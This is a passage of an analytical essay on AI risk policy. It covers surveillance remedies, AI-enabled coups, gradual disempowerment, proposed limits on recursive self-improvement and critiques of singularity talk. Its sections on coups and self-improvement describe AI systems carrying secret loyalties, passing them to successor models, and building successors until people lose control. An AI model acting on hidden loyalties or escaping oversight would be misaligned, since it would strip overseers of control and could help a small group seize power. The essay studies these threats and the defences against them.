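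*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises the surveillance remedy. In the discussion beneath the essay, its author conceded that some of the wording had been unfair to Bostrom, who does discuss the dangers, but still denied that a weapon capable of starting a deadly pandemic would make mass surveillance necessary. That seems right about necessity, because restrictions on DNA suppliers, better air filters and faster vaccines could make such a weapon harder to build or much less deadly without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

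Growth affects steps 1 and 2 because it sets the rate at which people draw from the urn. Suppose people make 100 relevant inventions a year and one in 10,000 is a black ball. The average wait for a black ball is then a century. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the wait falls to ten years. The argument applies at any speed, but speed determines how long societies have to prepare. With a century, they could probably regulate dangerous technologies one at a time. A ten-year wait makes a general system of prevention more tempting, though faster research would also produce defences sooner.

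Errors would be a much bigger problem than in ordinary policing, because one missed attacker could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that 800 of the world's eight billion people try to build such a weapon each year, and that the monitoring system detects 99.9% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The police would have to investigate eight million innocent people a year, about 10,000 for every plotter. Even so, there would be a 55% chance that at least one plotter escaped detection in the first year. To reduce that chance to 1%, the system could miss no more than about one plotter in 80,000.

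Universal monitoring might therefore need far better AI than today's to provide the promised protection. The growth assumption matters here too, and it counts against starting early. A government that gave everyone a tag now would get the power to watch its opponents long before it got a reliable defence against a black ball.

The people who run the system could abuse it by listening to opposition meetings or letting their own allies build the forbidden weapon. Such abuse could also last. In his earlier note, Bostrom wrote that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable". A dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 34 years. If monitoring reduces the yearly chance to 0.02%, that period becomes about 3,500 years. A mistaken decision to introduce universal monitoring could be almost impossible to reverse.

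Bostrom suggested that cryptography might make centralised control harder by keeping more of people's lives private. That protection now looks somewhat less dependable. Sanders reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, though US agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat to the public.

### How a small group could seize a state

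Dictators and people who attempt coups have always needed helpers, and helpers can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit did not carry out the planned assault on the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle:

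1. Seizing a state now requires the cooperation of many people.
2. AI that surpasses top experts in strategy, weapons development and hacking could replace much of that cooperation.
3. A few people could control this AI by making it loyal to a leader, by hiding a secret loyalty in it or by keeping the best systems to themselves.
4. A small group could therefore seize power, even in an established democracy.

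Forethought's summary *AI-enabled coups* lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters. Wiblin (2025) distinguishes three routes to a coup in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. Plotters could take over existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

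The growth assumption matters mainly at step 3, and Wiblin lists automated AI research and the speed of improvement among the risk factors. A company's exclusive access to the most capable AI matters only while it is well ahead. If capability keeps doubling every six months, rivals six months behind have AI half as capable as the company's, which they could still use to detect and resist a plot. On the accelerating curve in the table, after three and a half years, the same lag leaves them with AI about a 76th as capable. Self-improvement also makes hidden loyalties more dangerous, because a system that helps to train its successor might pass on its loyalty while people inspect less and less of the work.

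Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's drones, a plotter who controlled one company would control only a third of them. This protection requires suppliers of similar quality, so an intelligence explosion at one company could remove it when it was most needed.

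If progress is fast but not explosive, exclusive access to advanced AI is less of a worry, but obedient machines are still as much of one. A president who wanted drones to fire on protesters would only need drones that could do what soldiers can already do and would not refuse. Buying enough of them would take years and show up in budgets, so a legislature would have a chance to require safeguards. Even with superhuman planning, plotters would still need some soldiers or police officers until machines could do the physical work of holding a city.

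The fear of permanent dictatorship follows from the same reasoning. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed 205 of them. Loyal AI could replace the insiders who might turn against a dictator, which would prevent the most common kind of overthrow. The AI would not need to be superintelligent to do this. To be permanent, though, a dictatorship would also have to survive foreign enemies, economic failure and the death of its leader.

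### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose power without a plot to seize it or an intelligence explosion. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute, each organisation has a reason to use it, and people lose some of their influence. Losses in one area can cause losses in another, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

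The US government gets over 80% of its revenue from individual income tax and payroll taxes, which come largely from wages. If it got most of its money from a few AI companies instead, a general strike would cost it much less, and those companies would have more influence over it. Even if people kept the right to vote, officials might have fewer reasons to care how they lived.

Governments that depend on oil money are a partial comparison, and many of them are undemocratic. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Depending on such income therefore does not always destroy a democracy, and strong institutions might protect people from the similar effects of AI.

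None of this requires doublings to get shorter. It does require AI to replace people in most economically and politically important work, which is a large assumption, but the argument would still hold if that took 50 years. With slower progress, voters would have more time to protect themselves while they still had influence, perhaps by giving every citizen shares in AI companies, but there might be no single step alarming enough to make them act.

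The remedies for a coup would not address this problem either. An auditor who searched for secret loyalties would find nothing wrong, because every system could be doing what its owner had asked.

### Proposals to limit self-improvement

AI companies have begun to propose limits on the feedback loop itself. In its June 2026 statement, Anthropic described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI makes development ever more efficient while people direct it, or AI systems build their successors by themselves. It thought the second was the most likely next stage, but the case for limits relies most on the third. In that future, the occasional misbehaviour seen in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as each model builds the next, until people lose control.

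Anthropic concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to the headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), the company urged a global pause, which goes further than that conclusion. Anthropic's commitment was conditional, in that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it.

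On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a milder measure, a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and suggested that developers should have to wait before using a new model to help improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

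A fixed wait would have little effect on ordinary progress but a large effect on an explosion. A 14-day wait would make the cycle about 12% longer if each new model took four months, but 15 times as long if each took one day. Because the wait sets a minimum time for each step in a chain where each model builds the next, it prevents infinite growth at a finite date. It still allows a great deal of growth, as the table shows for a chain in which each model doubles the efficiency of AI software.

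| Waiting period | Most steps in a year | Largest yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

Training time and a shortage of chips would keep real gains well below the first figure, but the table shows why critics consider 14 days too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations would reach a critical level of capability, in which case six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. A company could also use its older models for research during each wait. Amodei called the measure a "first small step", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

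Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the United States is not many years ahead of China, that would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. The case for an immediate pause is weaker if progress is fast but not explosive, because regulators could test each model and tighten the rules as evidence arrived. There would still be some case for a pause, since an unsafe system can do great harm even if it cannot build a better one.

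OpenAI made its own proposal later the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that on a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said he wants AI companies to agree on common limits to how fast, as well as how far, self-improvement goes. He does not expect the limits to be permanent, because he thinks people will get smarter too.

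Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is right if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. It is too harsh if an independent body decides when a threshold may rise, because a limit that changes with the evidence can still stop a company today. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

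OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Like the pretraining loss that Kaplan discussed, perplexity doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on perplexity alone would be easy to meet without slowing self-improvement.

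### Who would enforce a limit

A company can restrict its own research, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has done so. One of Amodei's proposals is to embed independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. To enforce a waiting period, these evaluators would need records of which projects each model worked on and how many chips it used. They would also have to decide what counts as improving AI, since fixing a bug in training software could be routine maintenance or the step that makes the next model possible.

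Governments, unlike evaluators, can impose penalties, and the United States has shown that it can act quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two latest frontier models. But that order restricted who could use finished models, and customers notice when they lose access to a product. Nobody outside a company would notice if it used a new model for research on day 10 instead of day 14.

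An international agreement would be harder still. Anthropic says that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that the chips have many other uses, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify such agreements, but notes that the methods and trust this required took decades to build.

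Inspecting large data centres would be far less intrusive than making eight billion people wear cameras, but the difference could shrink. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimated for recent years, training an equally capable model four years from now would take about 77 chips. Inspectors would then have to inspect ordinary offices. A limit on self-improvement could slow this trend by slowing research, but a permanent ban on a fixed level of capability might eventually require surveillance close to Bostrom's.

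A limit also gives power to whoever is exempt from it. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued in June that a company worried about self-improvement should let everyone except itself use its best model for frontier research. Howard accused Anthropic of doing the reverse and increasing the imbalance of power. His alternative would spread power more widely but, contrary to his claim, it would not stop the frontier from advancing, because rivals could use the model to build a better one. On the December podcast, Altman said that limits on the speed and extent of self-improvement mattered more to him than giving everyone access first.

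The temptation to cheat on an agreement depends on the growth curve. If doublings take equal time, a company that secretly gains six months on its rivals ends up twice as far ahead, a valuable lead that may not justify risking the penalty. If each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, the same six months could eventually put it 76 times ahead. Companies and governments would therefore find an agreement easier to keep if progress were merely fast, and would need much stricter inspection to prevent an intelligence explosion.

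## The charge that singularity talk distracts from or serves existing power

Many warnings about self-improving AI come from the companies building it, and critics have long suspected that such talk suits those companies. They charge that focusing on a future event distracts from present harms, that the idea of a singularity hides the people who direct technology and helps corporations escape democratic control, and that belief in it is a religion expressed in technical terms. Each charge combines claims that evidence could test with claims about what people want.

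| Charge | What evidence could test | Claim about motive |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Warnings about future AI reduce attention to present harms | Companies issue warnings to avoid scrutiny |
| Ideology | Talk of self-driven progress makes it harder to hold people responsible | Executives develop AI to gain immortality and power |
| Religion | Believers keep their forecasts whatever happens | Believers want salvation |

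### Whether the future crowds out the present

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, argued that alarm about a machine takeover distracts people from the nearer danger of handing control to machines that cannot think. Each handover makes sense at the time. Nobody does long arithmetic on paper when they have a calculator, and a doctor who overruled a more reliable diagnostic program would risk a malpractice suit. But people tend to overestimate how much programs understand, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Dennett feared "machines that are basically clueless in almost all regards" holding authority far beyond their competence.

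Robodebt, a simple program that divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, fits that description well. Machines have become much more capable since 2015, which weakens Dennett's worry about misplaced trust but strengthens his worry about lost skills, because people have less reason to keep their own skills when a program works better. Both worries are reasonable, but Dennett offered no evidence that talk of the singularity makes people neglect them.

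Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) is more specific about who loses out. Its examples include workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who labelled training data for a median wage of $2.75 an hour, and Uyghurs, whom governments can try to pick out with face recognition. An intelligence explosion would threaten a Google executive and a Mechanical Turk worker equally, so the essay argues that discussing it drowns out the complaints of people whom AI already harms. As evidence, it notes that the AI researcher Stuart Russell gave algorithmic bias only a handful of pages in a 300-page book. That is a fair criticism of the book, but it doesn't show that Russell's readers came to care less about bias.

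In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on readers in three online experiments. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and the hypotheses were registered in advance. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the tone consistent, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

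The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how much people who saw these headlines differed from the control group in their ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

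| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

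The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would pass by chance. Only the fall in perceived impact in Study 2 supports the distraction charge, and it did not recur in Study 3. The margin of error in Study 3 makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is far too small to support the claim that doomsday stories make people forget about bias.

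The experiments are limited because participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also report more worry about every risk, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on runaway AI cannot spend the same day on welfare algorithms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

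Some evidence about officials also counts against the charge. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by AI committees in US states and found that 44% discussed misinformation and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals, a subject that appeared in 48% of the academic papers used for comparison. Since none of the reports raised this risk, it can hardly have taken up the committees' time. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that African AI policies, where they dealt with safety at all, overwhelmingly addressed near-term problems. It warns of the opposite omission, since those policies give less attention to the concentration of power and the erosion of democratic accountability. Critics of corporate power would also lose if governments dealt only with harms that had already happened.

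Governments have sometimes put catastrophe first, as Britain did at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. That June, the journal *Nature* had published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", which *Big bang, low bar* examines. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument behind such appeals:

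1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, turns public debate towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. It therefore distracts from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for step 1. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains the increase better than fear of extinction does. Executives in other industries were already powerful, and tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play down risks. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of existential risk increased.

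These are good reasons to say that the critics have not proved their case, but they do not disprove it. Interest in AI ethics might have grown even faster without the competition. Much of the evidence also dates from before limits on self-improvement became a serious political proposal, so legislators may now face a harder choice between subjects. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. That affiliation is relevant, but it does not make the reasoning wrong.

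Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

A future threat could also do harm by excusing present abuses instead of hiding them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes people accepting present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. Such people would know about surveillance and accept it anyway, so a survey of concern would not detect the problem. One example is Bostrom's freedom tag, the camera necklace from his discussion of universal monitoring. *Current Affairs* complains that he estimated the scheme's cost at under 1%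 of world GDP but had little interest in listing its possible abuses. Researchers could test this version of the charge by asking whether people accept more surveillance after reading about catastrophic AI. This version seems more plausible than simple distraction, because governments have often used real threats to justify powers that they later kept.

### Who disappears from the story

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, thinks the way people talk about AI changes how they treat each other. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called AI a belief system rather than a technology. His best example was credit scoring. Americans borrowed money they did not need because they knew simple programs would then rate them more highly. Their foolish borrowing made the software appear intelligent, and lenders kept trusting the scores during an epidemic of personal bankruptcies.

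Lanier also objected that believers tolerate bad software now because they expect brilliant software later. He wrote that people had shown no sign of being able to write a program that could begin designing its own successors. That claim is now out of date, since AI helps to develop its own successors. The credit example has held up better because it does not depend on a prediction about what computers will never do.

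Lanier's later essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014) argues that translation programs learn from the work of human translators, which enriches whoever runs the computers. Lanier compares saying that the translators are "helping the AI" to telling labourers that a pyramid serves a god when it serves an elite. His claim about who profits is empirical, since anyone can check who gets paid. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, goes further in an interview with Time. She says that imagining a sentient machine with no humans involved is "part of a concerted effort" to hide what is going on. The poorly paid workers certainly exist, but the concerted effort is a claim about motive, and a careless habit of speech could hide the workers just as well.

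Lanier told UnHerd that people could use AI to destroy themselves, and that how they describe the technology affects their ability to handle it. In remarks reported by NAB Amplify, he said that the more people imagine AI as invading aliens, the less responsibility they take for it.

Growth equations used to study self-improvement, such as dA/dt = k·A^p, have no separate term for a board's decision to approve a data centre or a legislature's decision to forbid one. These decisions affect k, which the calculation treats as a constant. If a legislature halves the number of chips that companies may use for research, k falls and the predicted date moves later. A forecast that omits this dependence can make a political choice look like a natural process, even if the forecaster did not intend it to.

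### The argument about corporate sovereignty

Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, turns the complaint about hidden people into a theory of corporate rule. He defines the singularity as the total merger of human consciousness with technology, so that people stay relevant once AI surpasses them. This is closest to Kurzweil's vision, and differs from both Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's prediction horizon. The argument runs roughly as follows:

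1. People always develop technology for economic, political or personal purposes, and it operates within existing relations of power.
2. Corporations and futurists describe general AI as the next stage of evolution, which conceals those purposes.
3. The desire behind the project is immortality for a technological elite.
4. Sovereignty is the highest authority over how people live, and a corporation can claim it as well as a state can.
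5. AI makes work and social life depend on corporate networks, and the profits help corporations to escape regulation and taxes.
6. Developing AI is therefore a means of establishing corporate sovereignty, which the singularity would make permanent and free of democratic control.

For step 4, Davis draws on the geographer Joshua Barkan, who argues that states gave corporations the rights of citizens without the same responsibilities. Corporations therefore depend on the law while competing with the states that make it. Davis extends this argument beyond law, taking sovereignty to mean the power to make the final decision.

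Step 3 is a claim about motive and has little evidence behind it. Google's investment arm founded a company to "solve" death, and the investor Peter Thiel has put money into cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. These facts show that some rich people want to live longer, but not that this desire guides AI development, which competition for profit could explain by itself.

Step 5 is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on immortality or a singularity. A company that runs the software for a country's hospitals and tax office has great influence over that country's government. But Davis's examples of escape from the state are weak. He mentions Google barges that could operate in international waters, but Google described them as a place to show new technology and abandoned them in 2014. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 also showed that a state could still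 make the final decision about a leading company's most advanced models.

Davis calls the singularity "a possibility, not a probability", so his conclusion about permanent corporate rule is also only a possibility, but the dependence in step 5 is already visible. His case would be easier to defend without the part about eternal life.

### The movements behind the idea

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a historical version of the ideological charge in the journal *First Monday*. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL* by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, singularitarians want to bring about a good singularity, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

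Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from values rooted in 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their account, eugenicists' racism, classism and prejudice against disabled people remain widespread in the AGI movement. They say its systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while its language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps it evade accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems with defined tasks, for which people can develop safety procedures.

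The historical claim has some basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But a movement's origins do not show what its members believe now. Surveys and hiring records would be needed to establish whether old prejudices are still widespread among AI developers. The acronym also groups people who want opposite things. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity, whereas Yudkowsky, who once hoped to speed it up, now campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

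The recommendation does not depend on the history. A program that reads X-rays is easier to test than one that might do anything, regardless of its developers' views on eugenics. But a defined task is not enough to make a system safe. The problem with Robodebt was how its task was defined, even though the definition was very clear.

### The resemblance to religion

In a 2011 review of Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Gray wrote that the singularity "echoes apocalyptic myths" in which a world-changing event interrupts history. He compared Kurzweil's vision of an intelligent universe with that of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who believed that matter was evolving towards a single self-aware being. Kurzweil himself writes that the singularity will "infuse the universe with spirit" and that evolution moves towards a conception of God.

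The Oxford Martin School quotes a former Bible-school student who recognised her theologians' way of telling history in Kurzweil's epochs. The epochs lead up to the transfer, or "resurrection", of minds onto supercomputers. Lanier called these ideas a new religion "expressed through an engineering culture". *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* disputes that it is new, citing the historian David Noble, who traced religious hopes for technology back about a thousand years.

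Gray conceded that these affinities alone do not invalidate Kurzweil's arguments. His better objection is that Kurzweil gives evolution a purpose, which Darwin's theory does not, and then uses that purpose as a reason for people to pursue ever more knowledge and order. This counts strongly against Kurzweil's advice on how to live, but it does not affect his forecast of how much computing a dollar will buy in 2045.

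Davis likens futurists to Harold Camping, a preacher who said that the world would end on 21 May 2011 and then moved the date to October. The comparison can be partly tested by checking whether futurists also postpone their dates. Some AI forecasters did, including Good, but Kurzweil has kept his dates since 2005, and the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed moved theirs earlier. Revising dates in both directions as evidence arrives looks like ordinary forecasting.

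The comparison works better when people change what a prediction means. When nothing visible happened in May 2011, Camping said a spiritual judgment had taken place. Executives who announce the singularity without saying what would count against it are doing something similar.

Good's change of mind does not fit the religious pattern well. He had claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine. Gray (2023) reports in *The human era is ending* that by 1998 Good thought the word "survival" should be "extinction", because he believed international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. This is a political argument, which historians of arms control can assess without reference to religion. Gray still hears "echoes of religion" but accepts that AI threatens humanity.

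Current Affairs makes a related accusation, that the argument for worrying about superintelligence is a form of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything. The objection is good against arguments that rely on a one-in-a-billion chance. But Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. That figure may be badly wrong, but people routinely insure their houses against much less likely events.

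### What origins and interests can show

An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in an extremely dense state, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle distrusted the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Measurements of radiation left over from the early universe eventually persuaded most astronomers that Lemaître was broadly right. The corresponding evidence about an intelligence explosion is the returns to research, which do not depend on AI developers' religious beliefs or their desire to live longer.

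A claim is not false just because it is useful to a company, and this applies to the executives' announcements too. Some people who expect rapid progress have asked for stricter rules on their own industry. Amodei, for example, has proposed a waiting period. A sceptic can answer that established companies often welcome rules that hurt their rivals more.

A rule's design can help to settle this without guessing at motives. A licence costing $10 million would be trivial for Anthropic but might ruin a start-up, whereas Amodei's waiting period would burden the fastest developers most. A company that lobbies for the wait is therefore harder to accuse of protecting itself than one that lobbies for the licence. The company's own conduct still matters, and Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law.

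People on both sides also want some of the same powers over AI companies. Secrecy kept the Dutch court from assessing SyRI, and it would make a limit on self-improvement impossible to enforce. A law that let independent inspectors demand models and records would help with both problems. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulating current systems, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes a similar view of the whole dispute.

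The overlap is only partial. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased material from training data might do nothing about existential risk. An agency with 20 inspectors, for example, would have to decide how many to send to welfare offices and how many to data centres, so attention to one danger would take attention away from the other.
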